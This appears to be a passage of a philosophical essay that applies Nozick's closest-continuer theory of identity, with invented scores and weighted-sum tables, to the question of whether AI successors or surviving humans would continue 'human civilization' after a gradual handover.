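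This choice could decide the verdict on a gradual handover. If AI systems take over one job at a time, each year's society is easily the closest continuer of the previous year's, and the chain may lead to the AI successors. But someone who compared both claimants directly with today's civilization might find that a human enclave was closer, if its people still held elections and buried their dead. The options in between could also lead back to the humans if the AI systems later failed permanently and the humans continued some earlier stage closely enough.

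### The Vienna Circle in two places

Nozick's best example here is the Vienna Circle, a real group of philosophers and scientists who met in Vienna between the world wars until the Nazis drove its members abroad. In Nozick's version, the group has twenty members, three of whom end up in Istanbul and keep meeting to discuss philosophy throughout the war. In 1943 they hear that all the others are dead, and they announce that they are now the Vienna Circle, meeting in Istanbul. In 1945 they learn that nine other members had reached the United States and had gone on meeting there. The three cheerfully admit that they were mistaken, and that the group in America is the Vienna Circle while theirs is only its Istanbul offshoot.

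Nothing about the Istanbul meetings changed in 1945. The three had already been wrong in 1943, because of meetings on another continent that they knew nothing about. *Personal Identity as a Social Concept* (Hayman, 2010) compares the story with one by the philosopher Derek Parfit about a club that stops meeting until some of its members revive it under the old name and rules. Parfit thinks that once we know these facts, there is nothing left to find out about whether it is the same club, whereas Nozick's three philosophers think they did find something out.

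If the news of 1943 had been true, three of the twenty members would have been close enough to be the Circle. Even the nine in America were less than half of it. By that standard, a small enclave with a few percent of the world's people might still be close enough to be human civilization if it had no rival.

But Istanbul and America are easy to compare, because both groups consist of original members who do what the Circle always did, and they differ mainly in size. Suppose instead that nobody had reached America, but a publisher there had trained AI systems on the Circle's papers, and these systems now edited its journal, answered its critics and held a weekly seminar. The three in Istanbul would probably concede less readily. They would be original members, but the systems would be doing most of the Circle's work, and we could not apply Nozick's theory until we had decided how much each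 of those counts.

### The two ships, with numbers

Nozick describes closeness in words, but a short formula makes it easier to see how the conditions interact. For an original *x* and a later thing *y*:

closeness of *y* to *x* = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each *s* is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully *y* carries on *x* along one dimension. Each *w* is the weight of that dimension, and the weights add up to 1. Then *y* is *x* only if:

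1. *y*'s features grow causally out of *x*'s.
2. *y* is closer to *x* than any other continuer *z* that exists at the same time.
3. *y*'s closeness is at least *T*, the threshold for things of that kind.
4. On the stricter version, *y*'s closeness exceeds that of every *z* by at least a margin *M*.
5. No other earlier thing is a closer predecessor of *y* than *x* is.

The formula is a reconstruction. Nozick mentions a "weighted sum of dimensions" as one thing that might determine closeness, and he gives no numbers for the threshold or the margin. Adding up scores also lets a high score on one dimension make up for a zero on another. Somebody who believes that no civilization without human beings could be human civilization would therefore have to make the presence of human beings a separate condition, rather than just give it a large weight.

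Nozick picks out two relevant properties of the ships. One is an unbroken history, in which the ship continues through space and time while its parts change gradually. The other is having the very same parts in the same arrangement. For simplicity, let the repaired ship score 1 for history and 0 for parts, and the ship that the collector rebuilt from the old planks score 0 for history and 1 for parts.

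| Weight of unbroken history | Weight of original parts | Repaired ship | Rebuilt ship | Which is the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither, because they tie |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | The repaired ship, unless the margin has to be more than 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | The rebuilt ship, as Hobbes held in 1655 |

The top row is the case Nozick discusses. With equal weights, the ships tie, so neither is the closest continuer and neither is the ship of Theseus. Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, thinks equal weights are arguably right for something like a ship, which people value both as a physical object and for what its structure lets it do.

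Nozick adds that if only one of the two ships had existed, whichever it was, it would have been the original. If the collector had burned the old planks, the Athenians would have had Theseus's ship in the harbour. If the Athenians had never replaced any planks, and the collector had taken the ship apart and put it back together, the rebuilt ship would have been Theseus's. The weights are the same in all these cases, and only the presence of a rival changes. This fits how most people react to the puzzle, since they have little trouble calling the repaired ship the original until the rebuilt one appears. Nozick takes such reactions as support for his schema, though he grants that the schema may explain only how people think about identity.

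With equal weights, a ship on its own scores 0.5, and Nozick counts it as the original, so the threshold for ships can't be higher than 0.5. If the threshold for civilizations were similar, a continuer that carried on only half of what mattered would be close enough. But the threshold for civilizations might well be higher, since Nozick lets it vary with the kind of thing.

He is not certain that the ships tie. Perhaps nobody has settled the weights, because our concept of a ship isn't sharp enough to rank every combination of old parts and unbroken history. In that case, he says, it may be up to us to decide which ship is the original. Few people would mind deciding this about a ship, but most would object strongly if somebody proposed to decide, for convenience, whether they themselves would wake up after an operation.

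### Who sets the weights?

For persons, then, Nozick bases the answer on the person herself rather than on other people's convenience. "I have special authority in fixing who I am", he writes in a passage that Hayman quotes. One person may care most about her memories and plans and give her body little weight. Another may care so much about living in her particular body that no copy elsewhere could count as her, and each would be partly right about herself.

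This follows from his account of what a self is. Cooper explains that for Nozick there is no ready-made "I" at the start of a life. Among the experiences, thoughts and memories, there is at some point a thought that is aware of the others and of itself, the kind people express with the word "I". That thought groups the others together with itself, and the resulting group is the self. Later thoughts of the same kind repeat the grouping and include earlier stages of the self. Grouping requires some standard of closeness, so a self cannot come into existence without giving some things more weight than others. A ship does no such grouping, so its weights have to come from the people who make and talk about ships.

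A person's authority to define herself has limits. Cooper notes that nobody can define herself as a number, because the concept of a person comes with rules that she did not make. Hayman would restrict this authority further, objecting that Nozick leaves out society's say. Whether someone has died or merely changed matters to doctors, courts and relatives, but Nozick writes as if it were up to the individual.

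A nation may have something like the self that Nozick describes, with the authority to decide what matters most to its own continuity. Societies say "we" in constitutions, anthems and school history books, and they make choices that look like Nozick's weights. One country gives weight to descent by passing citizenship from parent to child, while another gives weight to birthplace by granting it to anyone born on its soil. Human civilization as a whole has a weaker claim to such a self, because no parliament or church speaks for all of it.

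Even if we grant it the authority, the split causes a problem. Displaced humans would probably give most weight to descent and to the parts of culture that need a body. AI successors might give most weight to knowledge and working institutions. Each branch would then be the closest continuer by its own weights. Coburn noticed that the same thing could happen to a person. Suppose a man counts as George by his own measure of closeness, but another close continuer of George, elsewhere in the galaxy, has a different measure by which he is George and the first man is not. Coburn presumes that there would be no fact of the matter about whether the first man is George.

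A branch's own conviction that it is the continuer proves little, so letting each branch judge only its own case would not help much. Nozick makes this point about the man who wakes up with half of your brain in a new body. He feels as if he is the original, but the duplicate felt that way too.

It seems better to use the weights of the civilization that existed before the split, because it was a single society and both branches would have inherited its standards. Shared standards are presumably why the three philosophers in Istanbul gave in so easily. They and the nine in America had belonged to the same group and agreed on what made it the Circle. If the three had believed that the Circle was whoever kept to its founding doctrines, and the nine had abandoned those doctrines, the news of 1945 would have started a quarrel.

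But a gradual handover has no obvious last day before the split. By the time anyone raised the question, AI systems might have been drafting laws and writing schoolbooks for a generation, and people who grew up with those books might give institutions more weight than their grandparents did. Setting the weights today would avoid this, but then people alive now would be deciding for everyone who came later. Nozick allows persons more freedom than that. In Barrette's account of the theory, a self treats its earlier weights like legal precedents, which it normally follows but can override.

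Barrette also shows the problem with leaving the self free to override them. He imagines a Jewish man during the Holocaust who can save his family only by convincing the Nazis that he is one of them. The man cannot lie convincingly, so he turns himself into a sincere Nazi, with a Nazi's loyalties and hatreds. By his new weights, he may still count as the same person. To Barrette, Nozick's theory seems to imply that identity survives every such change, which he finds implausible. He would count identity as surviving a radical change only if the change preserves or increases value, in Nozick's sense of uniting diverse things into a whole.

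The same worry applies to a society that kept revising what it meant by "human civilization" until its AI systems fitted the description. For a person, Hayman proposes giving family, doctors and courts a say as well. Human civilization has no such outsiders, so after a split only the two claimants could be consulted. But if one branch were closer under every reasonable weighting, nobody would need special authority to set the weights.

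## Which of the two comes out closer?

We need to put scores into the formula to find out whether one branch would be closer under every reasonable weighting. The scores here are invented, because nobody has measured how fully one society carries on another. The example is useful only for seeing which assumptions change the answer.

The dimensions are the four things "human civilization" might mean: a line of descent, institutions, a culture, and a people directing its own course. KunYuan's essay, *AI does not have to kill humans to end the human future*, gives a reason to score them separately. The biological species could be fully protected while its institutions were lost, or the other way round.

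| Invented scores | Descent | Institutions | Culture | Self-direction | Closeness at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, dependents case | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Humans, enclave case | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.725 |
| AI successors, either case | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.475 |

Humans get full marks for descent in both cases, since they are all children of earlier humans. Dependents score 0.1 for institutions because they keep their families, congregations and clubs but have no court or council. They still sing, cook and bury their dead, though few now practise law or engineering. The AI successors run nearly all the old courts, markets and ministries. They carry on the parts of culture that don't need a body, and they direct a whole society, though it is doubtful how far its direction is still ours.

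Suppose a claimant must reach a threshold of 0.5 and lead by at least 0.1. The threshold is the highest consistent with Nozick's verdict on the ships, and the margin is a guess.

### When the humans are dependents

With equal weights, the AI successors score 0.025 higher than the surviving humans, which is less than the margin. Neither reaches the threshold, so neither counts as human civilization.

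The result changes quickly with the weight of descent. Call that weight *w* and divide the rest equally among the other three dimensions:

closeness of the humans = *w* + (1 − *w*)(0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3

closeness of the AI successors = (1 − *w*)(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3

Surviving humans and AI successors come out equally close when *w* is about 0.27, and the humans are closer at higher values. With the threshold and the margin included, there are three possible results.

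| Weight of descent | Which is human civilization? |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.20 | The AI successors |
| About 0.20 to 0.34 | Neither |
| Above about 0.34 | The humans |

Two people could therefore agree on every fact and score and still reach opposite conclusions if one gave descent a weight of 0.15 and the other 0.35.

### When the humans have an enclave

In the enclave case, the humans lead by 0.725 to 0.475 at equal weights, which meets both the threshold and the margin. If descent has no weight and the other three dimensions count equally, the two sides tie at about 0.63. Any weight on descent, with the other three still equal, puts the humans ahead. The AI successors can lead only if institutions weigh more than a third, and how much more depends on the weight of descent. If descent has no weight, anything above a third is enough. If descent, culture and self-direction weigh the same,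 institutions must weigh more than about 0.54.

The AI successors have the same scores in both cases. The only change is that the humans now have a council, a court and schools of their own, which adds 0.275 to the humans' closeness. If the AI successors instead scored a perfect 1.0 for both institutions and self-direction, their closeness would rise to 0.65. They would still be behind the enclave, but the gap would be smaller than the margin, so the verdict would be "neither".

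Greater capability would not necessarily bring AI successors closer to continuing human civilization. An AI court might settle every dispute fairly within a second, by reasoning no human lawyer could follow. It would be a better court than any we have, but it might carry on less of what our courts do. How well organised the surviving humans are can therefore matter more than how capable the AI successors are.

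The example leaves out size. An enclave of ten thousand people would get the same scores as one of a billion if its institutions were equally complete. Nozick's story of the Vienna Circle, in which the larger group counted as the continuing Circle, suggests that numbers can matter. Someone who agreed could add size as a fifth dimension, and a very small enclave would then score worse.

### Is AI culture a continuer or a copy?

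The AI successors' 0.6 for culture depends on how they acquired that culture. Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word in an enormous amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers when it predicts badly. Its abilities therefore depend on what people wrote.

Nozick names two parts of continuity, "stemming from" and "similar to", in *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations*. Training gives AI successors the first. Copying does too, since technicians would have to measure you to duplicate you. A culture that machines copied from ours can therefore also be a continuer, and how close it is depends on how much of the old culture the machines keep up.

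Researchers' descriptions of today's models would lead to quite different scores. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) call AI both a mirror and an engine of culture. As a mirror, it gives back a simplified version of the texts that developers trained it on. The three researchers favour the view that large models are more like the printing press, the market or a bureaucracy than like a person. People can use a printing press to continue a culture, but the press doesn't continue it by itself. If AI systems stayed like that, they would deserve a very low score of their own.

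AI adds new things to culture. The best-known example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a game of Go against a human champion. AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose that move, which it had learned by playing against itself rather than by imitating people. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes such strategies as "alien" to human culture.

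AlphaGo's Move 37 was alien, but it belonged to Go, a game whose rules people had made and taught to each other for many centuries. Guilbeault and colleagues report that human players became more original and better after the move. Every living culture takes up things that its founders would have found bizarre. Novelty counts against continuity only when it crowds out the old practice, and here it enriched the way people already played.

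*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) goes further and argues that language models produce a "Machine Culture" of their own rather than imperfectly mirroring human culture. That would lower their score for similarity, but it wouldn't show that their culture came from somewhere else. American English, for example, is distinct from the English of Shakespeare's London but grew out of it. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) treats language models as both products of cultural evolution and new agents in it, a description that also fits any child who learns to talk.

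The better reason to doubt the 0.6 is that it may not last. As AI systems write more of the available text, later models learn increasingly from the output of earlier ones. Guilbeault and colleagues cite research in which models that learned from such output, generation after generation, represented the original material less and less faithfully. They also describe an experiment in which one model passed a preference on to another through sequences of numbers alone, even after researchers had filtered out every reference to the preference. AI systems might therefore pass on traits in a form that no human could read. Later models would still trace back to human writing, but they would carry less and less human culture. If the AI successors' score for culture fell to 0.2, their closeness at equal weights would drop to 0.375, below even that of the dependents.

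The humans' culture would drift too. Guilbeault and colleagues report experiments in which people's small errors of judgement grew into larger biases as they kept interacting with an AI system, and they didn't notice its influence. Dependents who got their songs, news and schooling from AI systems for a century might end up with a culture shaped more by those systems than by their great-grandparents. An enclave that ran its own schools would be partly protected.

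### Institutions with new members

The AI successors' 0.9 for institutions is high and open to question, but an institution can clearly continue after it stops serving its founders' descendants. Suppose the fishermen of a village start a fund for their widows. Two centuries later the village is empty, and the fund insures ships' crews all over the world, none of them related to the founders. It is still the same fund, because existing members always admitted new ones under the fund's own rules.

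AI successors could have a history like that. If human voters made AI systems citizens and the number of human citizens later dwindled, the state might continue much as the fund did. But if the humans had lost their standing, as they had with Moravec's ex-company, the AI successors would keep up the old routines without the old membership.

A score of 0.9 would then be too high. One could split institutions into routines and membership, and give the AI successors 0.9 for routines and 0.1 for membership. That would average 0.5 and lower their closeness to 0.375. At equal weights, the dependents would come out ahead if the AI successors scored anything below 0.8 for institutions.

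The dependents would still not be human civilization. Their closeness is 0.45, below the threshold, and no failure of the AI successors can raise it. To qualify at equal weights, the dependents would have to recover something themselves, such as their own court or control of their schools.

### What did the AI society grow out of?

The AI successors must also pass the closest-predecessor test, which the supermarket chain that bought the bakery failed. The most likely rival predecessor is the part of human society that built AI. Guilbeault and colleagues point out that the most advanced models require capital, computing power and data that only a few companies and states have, and that these few can steer culture through the models.

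Today's AI systems may be an even closer rival to human civilization as the AI successors' predecessor. The successors score 0 for descent from human civilization, since no human gave birth to them. But today's systems already write much of the code for the next ones, so the successors might score close to 1 for descent from today's systems. If they did, and we weighted the dimensions equally, an average of only 0.3 on the other three would be enough for today's systems to tie with human civilization.

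But it must be wrong to let any part of a thing compete with the whole. Suppose a man lost a leg yesterday. His body today is more like yesterday's body without the leg than yesterday's whole body. If the part without the leg could count as his closest predecessor, he would not be the man who went into hospital. The natural remedy is to compare things of the same kind. The AI industry of 2026 is not a second civilization, just as the man's body without the leg was not a second man yesterday. The industry has no criminal courts, schools for small children or foreign policy. Successors that ran all of these would have got them from the wider society.

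On this reading, the AI successors pass if they took over the work of society from inside, one job at a time. They could fail if a separate machine society existed first. If the stranded companies in Moravec's forecast had spent a century in space, developing their own laws and habits, and had then come back and taken over the Earth's ministries, they would be the closest continuer only of the offices they occupied on Earth. Their predecessor would be the society in space, and the case would be much like the supermarket's purchase of the bakery.

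The successors could also fail gradually, by dropping the functions they inherited. If they closed the schools and courts and kept only the computing, it would look more and more as if they had been continuing the AI industry all along, rather than human civilization.

### Can the weights give any answer you like?

A sceptic could object that the example proves nothing, because the result only reflects the opinion of whoever sets the weights. Someone who wants the humans to come out closer can give more weight to descent, and someone who wants the AI successors to come out closer can give more weight to institutions.

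Morreau (2010) makes a more radical complaint in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, and names Nozick among its targets. Morreau thinks that in general there are no correct weights to find. Suppose that one person resembles you more than another does, and then gains a few pounds. How much warmer or wiser would he have to become to resemble you as much as before? It is hard to believe that this question has even a rough answer. One could similarly ask how many working tax offices would make up for the loss of a language.

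Morreau grants that people can sometimes invent the weights. If somebody rebuilds the car James Dean crashed in, using some of the original parts, perhaps collectors and their lawyers can decide how many of those parts it needs to count as the same car. But Morreau denies that identity in general can depend on such decisions.

Counting dimensions, rather than weighting them, doesn't help. Add a third claimant to the puzzle, a society of people who have merged with AI, and suppose that only three dimensions matter:

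| | Closest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | Humans | Merged people | AI successors |
| Institutions | AI successors | Humans | Merged people |
| Culture | Merged people | AI successors | Humans |

The humans come closer than the merged people on two of the three dimensions, the merged people come closer than the AI successors on two, and the AI successors come closer than the humans on two, so none of the three is closest overall. This cycle has the same structure as a paradox about majority voting that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century.

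The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about this difficulty in the early 1950s. Roughly, if there are at least three options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking, and meets a few modest conditions, makes one voter a dictator whose preferences always prevail. Morreau replaces the voters with dimensions of likeness and concludes that one dimension would have to dictate the result. Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, illustrate how absurd that would be. If the shape of the nose were the deciding dimension, a stranger whose nose resembled Caesar's more than Pompey's did would be more like Caesar overall than Pompey was, whatever else was true of the two men.

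Arrow's theorem may not apply to this puzzle. It needs at least three candidates, and we have only two, though people who merged with machines could be a third. It also requires the rule to handle every possible combination of rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* reports the philosopher Susan Hurley's argument that this requirement is wrong when moral criteria replace voters, because a criterion, unlike a person, always ranks the same options the same way. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, agrees that the requirement is inappropriate for at least some choices between scientific theories, although related theorems with weaker assumptions still apply there.

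The example above avoids the theorem in another way, by using scores instead of rankings. But the economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains unless the scores are comparable from one voter to another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Here that means it must make sense to say that losing half of a civilization's institutions is a bigger or smaller loss than losing half of its culture. Morreau would deny that it does. Kroedel and Huber reply that the apparent lack of any way to weigh one dimension against another is ordinary vagueness, like that about how many hairs a man can have and still be bald.

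For civilizations, vagueness seems the better explanation. Nobody can say exactly how many courts are worth one language, but a country that lost every court for a year would surely have lost less of itself than one that lost every inhabitant, so we can make some comparisons. If the weights are only vague, clear cases can narrow them down. Nozick thought we could discover the order of importance of the dimensions from our judgements about identity. It would be circular to use the same judgements to find the weights and to test the result, but it is reasonable to find the weights from undisputed cases and then apply them to a disputed one.

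The bands of foragers descend from us but remember nothing of what came before, so they score 1 for descent and 0 for everything else. Their closeness therefore equals the weight of descent. Hardly anyone would call them human civilization, even if nobody else were left, so with a threshold of 0.5, descent must weigh less than 0.5.

In a hypothetical occupied country, a foreign power fills the ministries and courts with its own officials as posts fall vacant. The officials follow the old procedures but take orders from abroad, while the inhabitants keep their language, customs and families. The inhabitants might score 1.0 for descent, 0.1 for institutions, 0.9 for culture and 0.1 for self-direction, and the foreign administration 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Most people would say that the nation lives on in its inhabitants, not in the administration. If the other three weights are equal, the scores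 match that judgment only when institutions carry less than about 0.43 of the total weight.

But if the other three weights are equal, the AI successors beat the enclave only when the weight on institutions is above about 0.54. So anyone who weights those three equally and judges the occupied country correctly cannot prefer the AI successors to the enclave. If all four weights vary freely, some combinations with little or no weight on descent still put the AI successors ahead, but none that fits the occupied country puts them ahead by as much as 0.1. A defender of the AI successors would have to dispute the scores, for instance by arguing that no enclave could keep up half of the old institutions.

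The same two tests don't settle the dependents case. Descent can have any weight strictly between 0 and 0.5, and all three verdicts are possible within that range. The occupied country is a less helpful comparison here because its inhabitants have kept nearly all of the culture and the administration has almost none, whereas the dependents and the AI successors have equal shares. If the AI successors' culture drifted far enough from ours, the dependents would be more like the people of the occupied country.

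As Boyer-Kassem (2026) recalls in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn observed that scientists judge theories by shared criteria such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, but can weight them differently and be equally rational. They can still agree that an inaccurate, complicated and narrow theory is bad. In the same way, one person who gives descent a weight of 0.15 and another who gives it 0.4 could disagree about the dependents without either being mistaken, and still agree about the enclave.

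## Does the answer depend on whether the humans survive?

Every comparison so far has included both surviving humans and AI successors. If the humans died out, the AI successors would have no rival claimant, and on Nozick's theory that alone could make them human civilization. Several philosophers reject this kind of account because they hold that whether *x* is *y* depends only on *x*, *y* and the relation between them, not on any third thing. In *Personal Identity* (2003), the British philosopher Harold Noonan calls this the only *x* and *y* principle and defends it at length against Nozick.

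The principle sounds obvious in ordinary cases. To find out whether the woman at the door is the girl you sat next to at school, you might ask her about the teachers or check an old photograph, but you wouldn't need to know what unrelated people were doing elsewhere.

### Two men who remember the Gunpowder Plot

The argument that made the principle famous appears in *Problems of the Self* (1973), by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. He imagines that a man called Charles wakes up with new apparent memories, all of which fit the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Historians can confirm some of Charles's claims about the past, and other claims explain events that had puzzled them. This could suggest that Fawkes has come back to life in Charles's body.

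But whatever happened to Charles could have happened to his brother Robert on the same morning. They can't both be Fawkes, because then Fawkes would be in two places at once, and Charles and Robert would be the same person. There is also no reason to choose one brother over the other. It would be best to say that both have mysteriously become like Fawkes. But Robert's change doesn't affect the relation between Charles and Fawkes, so we should describe Charles the same way even if he is the only one who changes.

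Williams considered the objection that one changed man and two changed men may be different situations, which we can describe differently. With one man, we can at least ask whether he is the same person as Fawkes, but with two equal candidates we can hardly ask this. Williams granted that his argument is therefore not a proof, but he still thought that calling Charles "identical" with Fawkes would add nothing to calling him exactly similar. The difference between identity and exact similarity is clear for houses, but saying that two men have the same character only means that their characters are alike.

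Williams concluded that a person can't continue without the same body. Noonan thinks the argument also applies to bodies, because they can divide too. Williams had argued that a body that split like an amoeba would have a different history from one that didn't split, so a rule about bodies could treat the two differently. Noonan replies with the half-brain transplant, in which the transplanted half can have the same history whether the other half has died or is alive and thinking in somebody else's head.

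Civilizations can divide even more easily. AI successors could copy their laws, records and programs to a second continent and run two societies with equal claims. By Williams's reasoning neither would be human civilization, and so a single AI society wouldn't be either. But a human enclave could also divide into two, each half with its own families, schools and parliament. If the possibility of a second, equal claimant disqualified the first, nothing could continue a civilization. Nozick avoids this result by denying that the possibility alone disqualifies a claimant. On his theory a lone successor can be the original, even though neither of two equal successors could be.

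### The same machines with and without a rival

The invented scores for the enclave case show what rejecting the principle means for the AI successors. Descent has a weight of 0.15, and institutions, culture and self-direction share the remaining weight equally. The threshold is still 0.5 and the margin is still 0.1.

| Who is left | Humans' closeness | AI successors' closeness | Which is human civilization? |
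|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI successors | – | 0.54 | The AI successors |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.54 | The humans |
| Only the humans, in their enclave | 0.69 | – | The humans |

The AI successors score 0.54 whether or not there is an enclave of surviving humans, because they run the same courts and write the same songs in both cases. Yet they count as human civilization itself only if there is no enclave. Otherwise, they are an offshoot of it. If descent had a weight of only 0.05, the humans' lead over the AI successors would be smaller than the required margin, so the humans' status would also depend on the machines. The enclave would then be human civilization only if the AI systems on the other side of the world had broken down.

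How much the humans' survival matters depends on the weight given to descent. Above about 0.21, the AI successors fall below the threshold, so they aren't human civilization even if every human is dead. Below that, a surviving enclave always prevents them from counting as human civilization. Surviving dependents do so only when the weight is between about 0.20 and 0.21, because below that range the AI successors beat them by more than the margin. On these scores, human survival almost never changes the answer unless the survivors are organised.

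The principle as philosophers usually word it doesn't rule any of this out. If the enclave is human civilization, then facts about the enclave are facts about human civilization, not about a third thing. Noonan therefore rewords the principle in terms of events: if two events belong to the history of a single thing, they must also belong to the history of a single thing in any other situation where everything in that history still happens.

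For example, suppose that the AI successors are human civilization if all the humans are dead. Then a single history includes both the carving of Hammurabi's laws in Babylon and the judgment of an AI court in 2300. If an enclave of humans survives in the hills without affecting anyone outside, every event in that history still takes place. Noonan's version of the principle then implies that the carving and the judgment still belong to the history of one thing, which Nozick has to deny.

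Noonan argues that the denial leads to absurdity. The British philosopher David Wiggins had already objected that, on a theory like Nozick's, we could point at the rebuilt ship and say it would have been Theseus's ship if the repaired one hadn't existed. Wiggins thought this made no sense, because nothing could have been a different thing from the one it is. Noonan shows that Nozick can avoid saying this by holding that the same planks would have made up a different ship. But then Nozick has to say that, without the repaired ship, the rebuilt ship in front of us would never have existed, even though the same planks, arranged the same way, would have sailed the same seas.

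The status of the AI successors would also depend on whether any humans survived. If they shared the world with a human enclave, they would be a young society that began during the handover. If no humans survived, that society would never have existed, and the same machines in the same offices would be continuing a civilization thousands of years old.

Some changes depend entirely on what happens elsewhere. A woman can become a widow because of an accident on another continent, even if nothing in her changes at that moment. The philosopher Peter Geach called these mere Cambridge changes. In his example, Socrates becomes shorter than Theaetetus because Theaetetus grows. These cases are uncontroversial, but the dispute is over whether being the original can also depend on what happens elsewhere.

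For some things, identity perhaps can depend on what else survives. Baber (2024), in *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival*, grants that the closest-continuer theory breaks no rule of logic. She finds it plausible for ships and houses, because convention, sentiment and business interests may determine which is which. An insurer, for example, might have to decide whether a policy on Theseus's ship still holds after someone takes the ship apart and rebuilds it. She rejects the theory for persons, because we feel strongly that something with no effect on us can't determine whether we survive. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, defends Nozick's theory even for persons, arguing that theories confined to the person's own history face a problem they can't solve.

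A civilization seems closer to Baber's ships in this respect. It has no single consciousness that would end with it, and people have always had some say in what counts as the same city or the same church. So even someone who rejects Nozick's theory for persons could accept it for civilizations.

### A valley nobody knew about

AI successors could be in a similar position to the three philosophers in Istanbul, who called themselves the Vienna Circle until they heard of the larger group in America. Suppose that in 2200 the successors record what they take to be the last human death and announce that they are now human civilization. Forty years later, a survey finds 300,000 people in a remote valley, with schools, courts and a parliament that has met every year since before the handover. They had cut themselves off, and nothing they did had reached the outside world.

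If the AI successors reason as the philosophers in Istanbul did, they will withdraw the announcement. They will conclude that they never had their status, not that they lost it on the day of the survey. On this view, they had been mistaken for forty years about what they were, even though they knew everything about their own courts, archives and machines and were unaware only of the valley.

Nozick took his Vienna example to be a decisive refutation of the only *x* and *y* principle, but Noonan thinks it doesn't refute the principle at all. On his reading, the philosophers in Istanbul claimed a title that belonged to the group in America. A younger son might make the same sort of mistake if he believed his brother had drowned and called himself the duke until his brother came home. The younger son was never the duke, but he was the same man throughout, and his brother's return did not affect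 that.

On Noonan's account, every line that is continuous enough is the history of something, whether or not it has rivals. A name like "the ship of Theseus" or "the Vienna Circle" refers to whichever line continues most closely from the thing people originally named. A rival can therefore change which line the name refers to without changing the lines themselves. For example, the name can refer to one ship if only the repaired ship exists and to a different ship if only the rebuilt one does.

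Noonan adds that Nozick's description of the Vienna case is stranger than Noonan's own. According to Nozick, the same group goes to America in the real world and to Istanbul in the world as the three believed it to be in 1943, though nobody who reaches Istanbul in that imagined world reaches America in the real one. On Nozick's description, a new group also forms in Istanbul in the real world, though everything that happens there also happens in the imagined world.

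The history of languages supports Noonan. Spoken Latin developed into Italian, French, Spanish and several other languages, and none of them is now simply called Latin. Spoken Greek has one main descendant, which people still call Greek. If all of Latin's descendants except Italian had died out early, people might well have kept the name Latin for the one that survived. They would have spoken the same words under a different name, so it would be strange to conclude that Italian would never have existed.

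Noonan's account has problems as well. It requires the repaired ship and the rebuilt ship to have existed together from the start, a view known as multiple occupancy. It also conflicts with a claim that most people would accept. After the discovery, the AI successors might say that human civilization could have ended up with no humans in it. But on Noonan's account, "human civilization" now refers to the society in the valley, and that society could never have had the machines' history.

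To defend remarks like this, Noonan argues that "might have" can stand for different properties depending on the name it is used with. His example, taken from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is a clay statue called Goliath that begins and ceases to exist at the same time as its lump of clay. The lump might have been squashed into a ball and survived, but the statue could not have survived that. If the statue and the lump are nevertheless one object, as Noonan thinks, the difference must come from the names. This position is respectable, but elaborate for a problem that began with a story about a title.

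So the valley neither refutes nor confirms the only *x* and *y* principle, since Nozick and Noonan can agree that the AI successors should take back their announcement. They disagree about what makes the name correct. That matters a great deal to a patient facing brain surgery, because she wants to know whether she will wake up, not just whether somebody will have her name. But if we only want to know which society to call human civilization, both philosophers can give the same answer, and that answer can depend on whether the humans survive.

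*A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) formally separates descent from recognition in much the same way. It studies what happens when developers retrain or copy an AI system and somebody has to decide which later system inherits the original's obligations or character. In this framework, whether a feature of the old system has a descendant never depends on which other features are present. Which descendant people recognise as the successor is a further question. Similarly, the AI successors would descend from human civilization whether or not there was a valley, but whether people recognise them as its continuation could depend on the valley. Shkrob assumes this independence because it fits common ideas of succession, so the framework shows that the separation is workable but can't show that Nozick is wrong.

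### The old body that lingers

The humans might also survive only for a while. Nozick discusses the parallel case for persons in *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations*. In his view, a sick man survives if half his brain is transplanted into another body and his old body dies at once. But the old body, with the other half of the brain, might linger for an hour, two days or two weeks, and while it lives it is the closer continuer. If the man is therefore still in the old body, he presumably dies when it does, and Nozick finds it unfair that anyone should be "doomed by an echo of his former self".

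He thinks the man could survive in the new body if the overlap lasts a minute, but not if it lasts three years. After three years, the man in the old body has clearly been the patient all along, and the man in the new body doesn't become him when he dies.

People disagree about whether short overlaps are harmless. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a machine that records every cell of his body on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. The machine damages his heart, so he has a few days to live, and he spends some of that time talking to the replica by two-way television. The replica promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book. Parfit thinks it seems clear that the replica is someone else, since the two can talk to each other. But he thinks his prospects are about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would assume otherwise.

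It is hard to know how long an overlap for a civilization would be equivalent to a minute for a person. One could scale by lifespan. If a person lives for eighty years and human civilization is about five thousand years old, three years of a life correspond to nearly two centuries of civilization. Ten years of civilization correspond to about two months of a life, which is longer than any of the overlaps that trouble Nozick but far short of three years. A thousand years correspond to sixteen years, well past the point where he is sure. But proportion may be the wrong measure, because a decade in which an enclave rebuilt its universities might count for more than a century in which little happened there.

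Nozick's four ways of linking the stages of a thing give different results for such overlaps. Suppose the enclave is the closer continuer when the two societies separate but later dies out, and the AI successors would have been close enough if they had been alone.

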